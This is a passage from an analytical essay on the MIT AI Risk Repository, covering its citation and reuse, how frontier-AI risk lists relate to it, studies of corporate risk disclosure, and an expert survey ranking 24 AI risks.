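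Visitor numbers also leave out people who get the material second-hand. The MIT AI Risk Initiative evidently expects people to ask chatbots about its data, because it publishes a file of instructions for AI assistants. One instruction is not to present the datasets as legal, safety or investment advice.

Press coverage brought the Repository to people who manage risks for a living. FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance* introduced it to finance professionals, and Radical Compliance's *Repository of AI Risks Available* recommended it to compliance officers in the month the Repository came out. Radical Compliance wrongly told its readers that the spreadsheet describes each risk's potential severity. A compliance officer who believed this might think MIT had already done the hardest part of the assessment.

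The initiative counts more than 360 citations of its work. Weidinger and colleagues' 2021 taxonomy had about three times as many by November 2025, though it came out nearly three years before the Repository. Many citations are only passing mentions, so how the citing document uses the source matters more than the count.

The most prominent citations are in the *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The 2025 edition recommends comprehensive taxonomies for identifying risks early in a system's design, and cites the Repository as a well-known example. It also cites the Repository and AIR 2024 as examples of risk registers. This second use is a poor fit, because the report defines a risk register as a record of risks with "their prioritisation, owners, and mitigation plans", and the Repository had none of these in January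 2025.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) keeps its entry on risk registers but drops both examples. It cites the Repository as one of four taxonomies that can be a "starting point" for identifying risks in a particular field. Although it cites the Repository, the report groups risks in its own chapters into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks instead of using MIT's seven domains.

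These citations are not fully independent. Stephen Casper, one of the Repository's authors, was also on the writing team for the 2025 edition, and Bengio provided an endorsement for MIT's website. The citations are still a fair sign that specialists consider the Repository a standard reference.

### Who has reused the categories

Reuse is better evidence than citation because someone has had to work with the categories. The table lists the main documented cases.

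| User | What the user did | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Credo AI | Started from the Repository when building its own risk taxonomy | Credo AI, on MIT's website |
| IBM | Linked its risks to MIT's subdomains in AI Atlas Nexus | IBM |
| Eticas | Matched a privacy risk to MIT's list, AIR 2024 and IBM's Atlas | Eticas |
| AI Standards Hub | Drew on the Repository for a taxonomy with different categories | Leone de Castris |
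| Partnership on AI | Mapped real incidents to MIT's framework | Partnership on AI, on MIT's website |
| CSET and MIT | Classified more than 1,000 laws and policies by risk | CSET and MIT |
| Coggins and colleagues | Compared OpenAI's safety policy with the 24 subdomains | Coggins and colleagues |
| Rowe and colleagues | Checked a taxonomy of Reddit complaints against MIT's | Rowe and colleagues |

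The initiative gives a few more examples, including a governance toolkit called ResAI that incorporates its taxonomies. The initiative chose these examples and testimonials itself, so they leave out people who tried the Repository and gave up.

#### Policymakers

According to MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks*, the Repository could guide governments in developing regulations and give them a common language for discussing AI risks worldwide. So far, the activity has mostly been discussion. The initiative reports more than 50 presentations and other engagements, including talks at NIST and at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets.

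Thompson's slides for a talk to NIST, *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, list questions MIT could help the institute with, such as which risks deserve priority and which sectors are most vulnerable. Thompson also asks for NIST's help, for example with defining an AI incident. This is an offer to work together, and it doesn't show that NIST has adopted anything.

The clearest influence runs from NIST to MIT's AI Risk Repository, which includes NIST's profile of generative AI risks. A lead author of NIST's risk management framework also took part in MIT's survey of experts.

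The AI Standards Hub, which the British government supports, comes closest to a documented use in official guidance. Its taxonomy has its own categories, so it reuses MIT's content more than MIT's scheme. This suggests that a merged list can be valuable source material even for someone who rejects its structure.

Being cited in the *International AI Safety Report* is also not the same as being used in policy. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *International AI safety report 2026* that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. A minister who reads the report learns that risk taxonomies exist, but would have to look up the Repository to see its contents.

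#### Auditors

Slattery and colleagues hope that auditors will build on MIT's Repository, but Eticas, the auditor whose use of it is best documented, has used it only to a limited extent. A client can file the result of the leakage test under the Repository's privacy heading, but both the test and the grading come from Eticas.

Radical Compliance suggests a procedure for internal auditors. A committee from across the company first decides how the company will adopt AI. The auditors then ask each department how it might use AI and pick out the risks in the database that apply. Finally, they work with the departments on policies and controls, such as rules for how a chatbot deals with customers. The advice is sensible and would suit the hospital, but the article doesn't describe any company that has followed it.

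The best-known standards for managing AI don't depend on the merged lists either. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, requires an organization to list every control in the standard and justify including or leaving out each one. NIST's risk management framework, from the same year, has 72 subcategories of practices. Both mainly set out what people should do, so an auditor could use them alongside MIT's list of what might go wrong. Radical Compliance similarly argues that such frameworks may define a good process without naming enough risks.

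#### Companies

Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, gives the most specific account of reuse by a company. Its Harmonized Controls Framework connects more than 100 regulations, 80 risk scenarios and 100 controls. Ian Eisenberg, the company's head of AI, says in a testimonial for the MIT AI Risk Initiative that the Repository gave Credo AI "a structured starting point" for its own risk taxonomy. MIT's taxonomy of measures also influenced how the company organized its controls.

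The MIT subdomain name in Eisenberg and colleagues' Unified Control Framework supports this account. But Credo AI has more than three times as many risk scenarios as MIT has subdomains, so it must have added a lot of detail or material from elsewhere. Its customers may be working with some of MIT's categories without knowing it. Eisenberg doesn't say whether this has led any of them to test, delay or cancel an AI system.

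The other corporate testimonials are vaguer. Geoffrey Schaefer, a vice president at the defence contractor Leidos, calls the Repository "a key anchor in my AI Governance work". Kevin Fumai, a lawyer at the software company Oracle, praises it as a tool for teaching people about AI risks. Both statements are believable, and education was one of the Repository's intended uses. Neither describes a risk that the company would have missed without the Repository.

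#### Researchers

Researchers have used the categories most, mainly by checking company policies, laws and users' complaints against them. Much of this work comes from the Repository's own team or its collaborators, including the study of OpenAI's policy, the mapping of laws and the survey of experts. In the interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Slattery named this kind of research as one of three reasons for building the Repository. The Repository has clearly served that purpose, but a team's use of its own database is weaker evidence of demand than use by outsiders.

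Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies and civil society groups, has used MIT's categories for some of its work. Madhu Srikumar, who heads its work on AI safety governance, says that mapping incidents to MIT's framework helps it track patterns. But the organization's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025), a review of 50 companies, takes its structure from international reporting standards, including those of the ISSB and the Global Reporting Initiative. This makes sense because companies already use such standards when they write their reports, though it means the results can't be compared directly with those of a study that uses MIT's 24 subdomains.

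### Where the lists that bind developers come from

A harder test is whether merged references have influenced the risk lists that developers of the most capable AI systems have to follow. Governments write some of these lists, and companies write others in their own safety frameworks. The table shows the risks singled out in five of these documents, using the 2025 versions of the company frameworks.

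| Document | Risks singled out |
|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (September 2025) | Help with the same four kinds of weapons; cyberattacks and certain serious crimes by AI without meaningful human oversight; AI that evades its developer's or user's control |
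| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 (May 2025) | The same four kinds of weapons; AI that carries out AI research autonomously |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | The same four kinds of weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI that speeds up AI research; AI that undermines human control |

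These documents differ in legal force. California's act is law. The EU code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognized way to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. The companies can change their own frameworks whenever they like.

Nearly all the risks in the table fit into four or five of MIT's 24 subdomains, mainly cyberattacks and weapons, manipulation, dangerous capabilities, and AI pursuing its own goals. Five authors each picking a few risks from a comprehensive list would probably not have made such similar choices by chance. They evidently shared a concern about sudden, large-scale harm from highly capable models.

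#### Company frameworks

The company lists cannot have come from the Repository, which MIT released in August 2024. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each policy already covered some form of dangerous misuse and of AI acting autonomously.

Later changes don't follow the Repository either. OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion as a risk, but in April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address it through other policies. The Repository covers manipulation in two subdomains, which would have been a reason to keep it. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the EU code named the same risk, and said the addition built on its own research.

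Companies describe other ways of finding risks, such as threat modelling, in which analysts work out who might cause a harm, what steps they would have to take and where the system is vulnerable. For a biological weapon, they might ask at which step a novice would get stuck and whether a chatbot could help. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Meta uses threat modelling to anticipate how people might misuse its models, and Anthropic requires it as one of the safeguards for its more dangerous models. Threat modelling produces much more detail about one risk than a taxonomy does, but someone still has to decide which threats are worth modelling.

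A taxonomy could help people decide which risks developers should have to limit. Raman and colleagues' work on thresholds is the clearest published account of people consulting a merged reference while making that decision, and they ended up setting the reference aside.

#### The EU code

Three of the four risks named in the EU code have a clear source in the AI Act, whose preamble mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities, and problems with controlling AI systems. The EU published the act in July 2024, a month before the Repository appeared.

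The experts who drafted the code started after the Repository came out, so they could have consulted it. Their first draft, from November 2024, named six risks. The Repository would have given them many candidates to add, but they cut the list to four by dropping large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research.

There may also have been an indirect influence through the taxonomy of systemic risks that Uuk and Slattery helped write, but that taxonomy first came out in December 2024, a month after the first draft had named all four of the final risks.

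Besides the four named risks, the code requires a company to look for other systemic risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The company first lists candidates and then decides which are systemic. The Repository would be a natural place to look for candidates, although the code doesn't require companies to use it. If companies published these lists with their sources, outsiders could see whether a merged reference had helped.

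#### Voluntary reporting

Governments have also set up the Hiroshima AI Process framework, under which companies voluntarily report how they manage AI risks. Twenty-four organizations submitted reports in the first round. According to *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the new version from May 2026 refers to specific risk areas but doesn't ask organizations which risks they face or which measures address each one. A company could therefore complete a report without naming any of its own risks.

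In the United States, standards for internal controls are due in January 2027 under commitments that AI companies made in September 2026. It is too early to tell whether the standards will rely on a taxonomy.

This test relies mostly on timing. It shows that the binding lists did not originally come from the merged references, but it can't rule out that someone consulted a merged reference during a revision, because these documents don't have to credit their sources.

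### What the largest companies disclose

Saeri and colleagues at MIT have also used the 24 subdomains to study what the world's largest companies publicly acknowledge about AI risks. They took the 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and a random 100 from those ranked 101 to 1,000. A search of the companies' websites returned 13,999 results. A language model screened these and a person made the final decisions, leaving 539 documents, including an annual report from every company.

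A language model then classified passages about AI risks, and people checked every resulting match between a company and a risk. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognized that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it didn't describe a response. The team invited companies to correct the record. It reached 173 of them by email, and 16 replied.

Thirty-two of the 100 largest companies acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). The table shows their results for ten of the risks.

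| Risk | Largest 100 | Largest 1,000 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 35% | 16.1% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 29% | 11.0% |
| Compromise of privacy | 26% | 11.6% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 25% | 10.6% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 4% | 1.3% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 2% | 0.2% |
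| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 0.9% |
| Concentration of power | 0% | 0% |

The random sample of 100 companies represents 900, so the estimates for the 1,000 count each sampled company nine times. The 0.9% for competitive dynamics comes from a single company. The small percentages in the last column are very uncertain, but the broad pattern is clear.

#### What the percentages measure

These results don't show how many companies use the Repository. A company could acknowledge the risks without knowing the Repository exists, or use it without publishing anything about it. The study is itself an example of reuse, since MIT's researchers applied their own categories to other people's documents.

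The categories also affect the results. MIT puts cyberattacks and weapons in one subdomain, which the study shortens to "weapons & cyberattacks", so a bank that warns about AI-assisted hacking counts as acknowledging it. Most of the 35% probably had hacking in mind. The category for concentration of power is at the other end of the table, and a company is very unlikely to say in its annual report that it has too much power.

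Counts that use other definitions are higher. The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, found that 72% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, reported AI-related risks in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. It used annual reports filed with the SEC, in which companies describe risks to their own business. Many cited risks to their reputation or legal compliance. MIT's list has no heading for either because it classifies harms from AI, not threats to a company's profits. MIT's sample also covers the whole world, so the two sets of figures are compatible.

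Companies began writing about AI risks well before a merged list existed. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examines more than 30,000 annual 10-K filings from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. In a similar count by the research firm Arize AI, cited by MIT Sloan, the number of Fortune 500 companies naming AI as a risk rose from 49 in 2022 to 281 in 2024. Lawsuits, warnings from regulators and the spread of generative AI are more likely to explain this growth than any taxonomy.

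Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that public statements are an imperfect guide to what companies do, because some companies manage risks without mentioning them and others mention risks without managing them. The sample omits OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because they were not listed on a stock exchange. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and some companies in the sample fund the MIT group. The researchers say that no funder influenced the data collection, analysis or reporting.

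#### Risks without measures, and measures without risks

The researchers had also planned to record which measure each company took against which risk, but they gave up because companies rarely provided enough detail. A reader told only that a company has "an AI ethics committee", for example, could not know whether anyone had checked its hiring software for discrimination. Of the largest 100 companies, 71 reported at least one measure and 68 acknowledged at least one of the 24 risks, so at least three reported measures without acknowledging any of those risks.

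A shared list could help most directly with company risk reporting. If every company had to report its risks and its measures against them under the same headings, investors and regulators could see which headings a company had left blank. Saeri and colleagues propose a version of this with three levels. All large companies would report on a few common risks, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. Companies in vulnerable sectors would report on additional risks, such as fraud in finance. Companies would also report on risks specific to their role. For example, those that deploy AI would report on the risks from systems interacting with one another.

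Companies' current disclosures only partly fit such a scheme. Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if experts in MIT's survey had rated their sector as more vulnerable to it, by 7.4 percentage points for each step on a five-point scale. But even where the experts rated a sector as extremely vulnerable, companies failed to acknowledge the risk 77% of the time.

Developing general-purpose AI made no apparent difference to which risks companies acknowledged. Of the 13 companies among the 100 largest that develop it, 11 acknowledged discrimination and only 2 acknowledged that an AI system might pursue its own goals. Discrimination is already illegal in many settings where companies use AI, such as hiring and lending, so their lawyers have a reason to mention it whether or not it appears on MIT's list of AI risks.

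Under the proposed scheme, companies would have to account for specific risks, which would give the 24 categories a practical role they don't have now. Someone would have to decide which risks belong in the common core and which sectors are vulnerable to the rest. The researchers suggest starting with the ratings from their expert survey, so the scheme would depend on how reliable those ratings are.

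## Whether a comprehensive list can set priorities

Those ratings come from a survey in which the MIT and Queensland researchers tried to rank the Repository's risks. The taxonomy gives all 24 subdomains equal standing, so it doesn't help a manager who can address only three of them decide which three. A narrow framework at least reflects someone's decision about what matters most, which is lost when its risks are merged into a larger list.

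### What the counts suggest

The Repository records how often documents mention each risk, and a hurried reader could mistake these counts for a ranking. The table shows the counts that Slattery and colleagues published in April 2025 alongside the surveyed experts' mean severity ratings for the same risks, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Subdomain | Share of listed risks | Share of documents | Mean severity |
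|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 1% | 21% | 3.49 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 25% | 3.49 |
| Unfair discrimination | 6% | 63% | 3.44 or lower |

Discrimination has several times as many entries as competitive dynamics, the race between developers or states that gives them a reason to release unsafe systems. Yet the experts rank competitive dynamics among the three most severe risks and discrimination outside the top five.

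Counts of how often each risk appears are a misleading guide to priorities. Researchers can measure discrimination in today's hiring software, so they have written a lot about it. An author who lists bias by race, gender and age separately adds three entries where another author adds one. Counts also depend on which documents are included. Competitive dynamics appeared in 12% of the documents in August 2024 and 21% in April 2025, after the team added 22 documents to the original 43.

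A reader might take a high count as a sign that a risk is important, while Slattery and colleagues suggest that researchers look for gaps where the counts are low. Both are reasonable guesses, so the counts do not measure priority.

### How 272 experts rated the risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the 24 subdomains. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which also funded the study of company disclosures, funded this study and reviewed its design.

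The researchers justify the exercise by arguing that organizations have to choose which risks to address anyway. They cite NIST's point that resources are finite and ISO 31000's advice to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood. Earlier surveys had mostly asked about AI as a whole, and few had compared one AI risk with another.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. The researchers defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

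| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
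| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse |

They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organizations add no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Raters | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe (95% interval) |
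|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. Under pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points for every risk. All 24 still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and five had a chance above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

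The experts also rated who would suffer from each risk and who should deal with it. They considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable of 14 economic sectors.

### Whether the results amount to a ranking

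The first and fifth risks are only 0.05 points apart on a five-point scale, so the order within the top five means little. All five intervals for the probability of catastrophe also include the range from 16.9% to 18.1%.

Two risks can differ even when their intervals overlap. The gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is 8.7 percentage points. If two separate random samples had rated them, the 95% interval for that gap would run from roughly 2 to 15 points, so experts probably do see these two risks differently. However, there is no good statistical reason to rank dangerous capabilities above weapons and cyberattacks.

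#### What a mean severity hides

The mean severity is the average of the five level numbers, weighted by the probability *p* that experts gave each level:

mean severity = 1*p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + 4*p*₄ + 5*p*₅

An expert who splits the points equally between "substantial" and "severe" arrives at 3.5. So does one who splits them equally between "minor" and "catastrophic", although the first sees no chance of catastrophe and the second sees a 50% chance.

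Mean severity also treats each step on the scale as equally large, although each level covers financial losses roughly a hundred times those of the level below. If a catastrophe cost exactly $100 billion, the chance of one would add $21.5 billion to the expected loss from dangerous capabilities and $12.8 billion to the expected loss from false information. A "severe" outcome, even if it were certain, could add no more than $10 billion. Ranking by likelihood-weighted impact, as ISO 31000 advises, would therefore separate two risks that have almost the same mean severity.

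The ranking also depends on the scenario. Competitive dynamics and false information are in the top five by severity under business as usual, but environmental harm and inequality replace them among the five risks that stay above 10% after pragmatic mitigations. Environmental harm's place on the second list is based on the opinions of 34 people, the fewest raters for any risk.

#### Severity and concern

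All 272 experts also saw the full list and chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities tied at 21.6%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the most popular choice got only about twice that.

Three of these five risks were also in the top five by severity. But overreliance and unsafe use came 8th by concern and 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own fields may have been more salient to them, or that the severity scale missed something they cared about. The second explanation seems plausible for overreliance, because MIT's definition includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, and none of the scale's ten kinds of harm obviously covers either.

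The scale fit the welfare of AI systems even worse, because it did not cover harm to AI systems. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts and warned against taking its low rating as a sign that it is unimportant.

#### How the list shapes the ranking

How a taxonomy divides risks affects which ones rank highest. Cyberattacks and weapons share a subdomain, for example, and the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe can't be lower than the chance for either alone. A broad category therefore has an advantage in the ranking over a narrow one. If the researchers had split this subdomain in two, both halves might have ranked lower.

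Some categories also share scenarios. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "weapons" and "dangerous capabilities". Two of the top three places may therefore partly reflect the same fear. According to the study's supplement, however, the taxonomy's designers meant its categories to be mutually exclusive, while Slattery and colleagues say that the domains are not.

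Because the risks overlap, their probabilities cannot be added up. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they were 18 names for the same event, the chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they warn against inferring one.

Competitive dynamics are also hard to rank because they cause harm mostly by making other risks worse. Slattery described them to MIT Sloan as "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Ranking them beside cyberattacks is somewhat like ranking a cause beside one of its possible effects.

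#### What the experts were not asked

A severe risk is a poor place to spend money if nothing can be done about it. To decide between two controls, someone has to estimate how much harm each would prevent for its cost:

value for money = (harm without the control − harm with it) ÷ cost

The study provides only weak evidence about the numerator of this fraction and none about the denominator. Experts estimated that pragmatic mitigations would cut the probability of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by about 10 percentage points, to 7%, and from concentration of power by about 7 points, to 11%. This could mean that the risk from competitive dynamics is easier to reduce. But the researchers deliberately described the mitigations vaguely, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

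Saeri and colleagues concede that they did not ask about feasibility, effectiveness or cost. They add that a catastrophic risk with no known remedy may call for a different approach, such as a moratorium, than a moderate risk that is easy to fix. None of the five classification schemes in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's database of measures covers cost or effectiveness either, so someone with a short list of risks would then have to rank a long list of measures.

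### How far to trust the probabilities

Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because they thought generalist forecasters would lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. This choice probably made the estimates less well calibrated, meaning that events the experts call 20% likely may not happen 20% of the time. The researchers cite evidence that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

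People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than other experts. The team could track 826 people it had invited directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others nominated themselves through a public form. Among the experts who gave their region, 79% were from Europe or North America.

If every expert exaggerated by the same amount, the probabilities would be too high but the order of the risks would stay the same. A bigger problem for the order is that a different group of experts rated each risk. People who study weapons may be more alarmed about their subject than people who study privacy are about theirs, so a higher rating could reflect either a worse risk or a more worried group.

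Comparisons with forecasts don't settle the matter. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but one tournament defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, while the threshold in this study was only 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, which is a loose standard because an estimate of 20% would meet it even if the forecasters had said 2%.

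The two thresholds for catastrophe, $100 billion and 1 million deaths, are not equally high. Together they equate one death with $100,000, while American regulators usually value preventing a death at more than $10 million. An expert who thought mainly about money could therefore rate a risk as catastrophic much more readily than one who thought about lives. Saeri and colleagues recognize this kind of mismatch and say fixing it would take a separate study.

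Some raters weren't sure what to count as harm. One asked whether to measure it in absolute terms or against what would have happened without AI, and gave the example of a formula that estimates kidney function. The formula overestimates kidney function in some groups, so fewer of those patients get transplants and more die waiting. But the alternative might be an expensive blood test that their insurance doesn't cover. The harm would be much larger if the formula were compared with perfect care than with no test.

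Slattery told MIT Sloan that the results are "the things that experts think are worth paying attention to now", and the evidence is good enough to support that. Saeri and colleagues go further when they argue that many risk frameworks, such as those for dams, would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable. But they also say that their percentages summarize beliefs, that 10% is only a reference level, and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it, so a regulator would need firmer numbers before using 10% as a trigger.

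### Three controls for one hospital

If the hospital with the medicines chatbot can afford three controls, it could use them on the three risks that the most documents mentioned in 2024, the three that experts rated most severe, or the three that its own staff consider most pressing.

For the last of these, suppose patients ask 20,000 questions about doses each year, 4,000 of them in a second language. At the error rates in the earlier example, 6% for these patients and 3% for everyone else, the chatbot gives 240 wrong answers to second-language patients and 480 to the rest. Second-language patients therefore ask a fifth of the questions but receive a third of the wrong answers. Nurses have also noticed that some patients with alarming symptoms consult the chatbot instead of ringing the ward.

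| Basis for choosing | Three risks |
|---|---|
| Mentions | Unfair discrimination; compromise of privacy; lack of capability or robustness |
| Expert severity | Dangerous capabilities; competitive dynamics; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm |
| The hospital's own exposure | False or misleading information; unequal performance across groups; overreliance and unsafe use |

The three lists share no headings, but the first and third are closer than they look, because a wrong dose could count as either poor robustness or false information.

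The list based on experts' judgments of severity is the least useful to the hospital, because the experts considered harm to the whole world. The hospital can't stop a race between AI developers, and it has little influence over the capabilities of a model that another company trained. The one sensible control it can take from the list is to protect its records against AI-assisted hackers.

The survey's sector ratings fit a hospital better. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated health care as highly vulnerable to loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance, with a median of 4 out of 5 for each. Two of these risks also appear on the list based on mentions. Counting mentions is a bad way to measure severity, but it favours familiar harms, which an ordinary hospital is more likely to encounter. The sector ratings still can't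 replace the hospital's own figures, because they also cover nursing homes, counselling and childcare, and three equal medians don't rank the risks.

Even with its own list, the hospital has to compare combinations of controls, because a ranking of risks can't show how one control changes the benefit of another. Suppose a pharmacist who reviews answers about doses would catch 80% of the errors, whatever the patient's language. That would stop 576 of the 720 wrong answers and leave 48 for second-language patients. Better translation could prevent up to 240 wrong answers on its own, but no more than those 48 after the pharmacist's review, so the hospital might do better to spend the money on reducing overreliance.

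### Who should do the ranking

Supporters of comprehensive lists can reply that people have to identify risks before they can rank them. The hospital's staff would not have counted errors by language unless somebody had thought of unequal performance, and consulting a list is an easy way to prompt that thought. The Delphi study also needed a list so that all 272 experts would rate the same items.

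Defenders of comprehensive lists can also argue that each organization should rank the risks itself. Under ISO 31000, organizations set their own criteria for judging risk, and Slattery, through MIT Sloan, advised business leaders to assess AI at the level of individual business processes.

This is a good defence of the list as a starting point. It does not support the recommendation in Slattery and colleagues' 2026 article that organizations use the taxonomies to inform how they allocate resources. A list can inform that decision by laying out the options, but the hospital's first two lists show that allocating resources by counts or global ratings alone could go badly.

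An organization that ranks risks by its own exposure has little reason to put competitive dynamics or concentration of power first, because most of the harm falls on other people. The study of company disclosures fits this pattern. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged either risk, though the experts placed both among the five most severe. Governments and research funders are responsible for addressing harms of this kind, so they are the natural users of a society-wide ranking, even a rough one.

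#### Acting without reliable estimates

Policymakers may have to act before anyone can rank the risks well. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (December 2026), an OECD blog post that gives its three authors' own views and not the organization's, uses "risk" for cases where people can estimate how likely an event is and how bad it would be, and "uncertainty" for cases where they can't reliably estimate one or both. For example, a government may know that AI can help with certain hacking tasks without knowing how many more attacks to expect, and if it waits for conclusive data, it could act too late.

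The post recommends a guide for policymakers that three researchers wrote with support from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The guide advises policymakers to rely less on predicting probabilities and more on making society resilient by reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread, and keeping the capacity to adapt as knowledge improves.

The hospital could apply the same idea by keeping a telephone line to a pharmacist, introducing the chatbot on one ward first, and ensuring that staff can switch it off without disrupting care. These measures would help against wrong doses, a cyberattack or a faulty update, so the hospital wouldn't need to know which was most likely. It would still have to decide how much to spend on the precautions and which ward should go first.

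## Whether lists change what people do

The case for using a list as a prompt assumes that readers will think of more risks and act on them. Nobody seems to have tested this with the MIT Repository or any other meta-review. Researchers have tested smaller lists and tools that suggest risks, usually in sessions of an hour or two with an imaginary product. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) found that researchers studying responsible AI tools more broadly had mostly checked whether the tools were usable, not whether they changed how people develop AI.

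### What developers report without help

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, studied what developers write about risk in their ordinary work. In July 2024 they collected 461,181 model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models, from Hugging Face. Only 64,116 cards (14%) had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of those the developer had not answered the template's request for risk details. Just 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, named any risks, and most of these repeated another card's text.

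The template already asks about risks, so a heading alone is evidently a weak prompt.

Rao and colleagues then compared the developers' risks with the first version of the MIT Repository and with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm. Developers wrote mainly about discrimination and toxicity (44% of the risks they mentioned) and system failures (37%). These two domains made up 27% and 24% of the incidents. The table shows the other five domains.

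| Domain | Developers | MIT Repository | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

A developer who read the Repository would see much more about misuse, the risk that developers' own reports most underrepresent relative to incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of incidents. The Repository would help less with misinformation, which makes up a smaller share of its entries than of the risks in developers' reports. The gap on socioeconomic harm is harder to judge, because newspapers rarely report slow damage such as worsening jobs as an AI incident.

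The share of model cards with a risk section fell from 17% in October 2022 to 14% in July 2024, while researchers were publishing new taxonomies at a steady rate. There is no sign in the cards that published taxonomies had changed ordinary documentation. Rao and colleagues suspect that many newer models are adapted from older ones and that the developers who adapted them reused the original text. The percentages depend on a language model that sorted most of the material and agreed with human coders about five times in six. A model card also doesn't record everything its developer considered.

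### Four tests of tools that suggest risks

Experiments can show more directly what a prompt does. *Farsight* (2024) tested a tool that shows people news of past incidents, along with harms suggested by a language model, while they write instructions for an AI feature. *RiskRAG* (2025) tested automatically written risk reports that draw on past incidents and the model cards of similar models. The tool in *Privy* (2025) takes people through a taxonomy of 12 privacy risks. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) built a system that ranks past incidents by their similarity to a new product.

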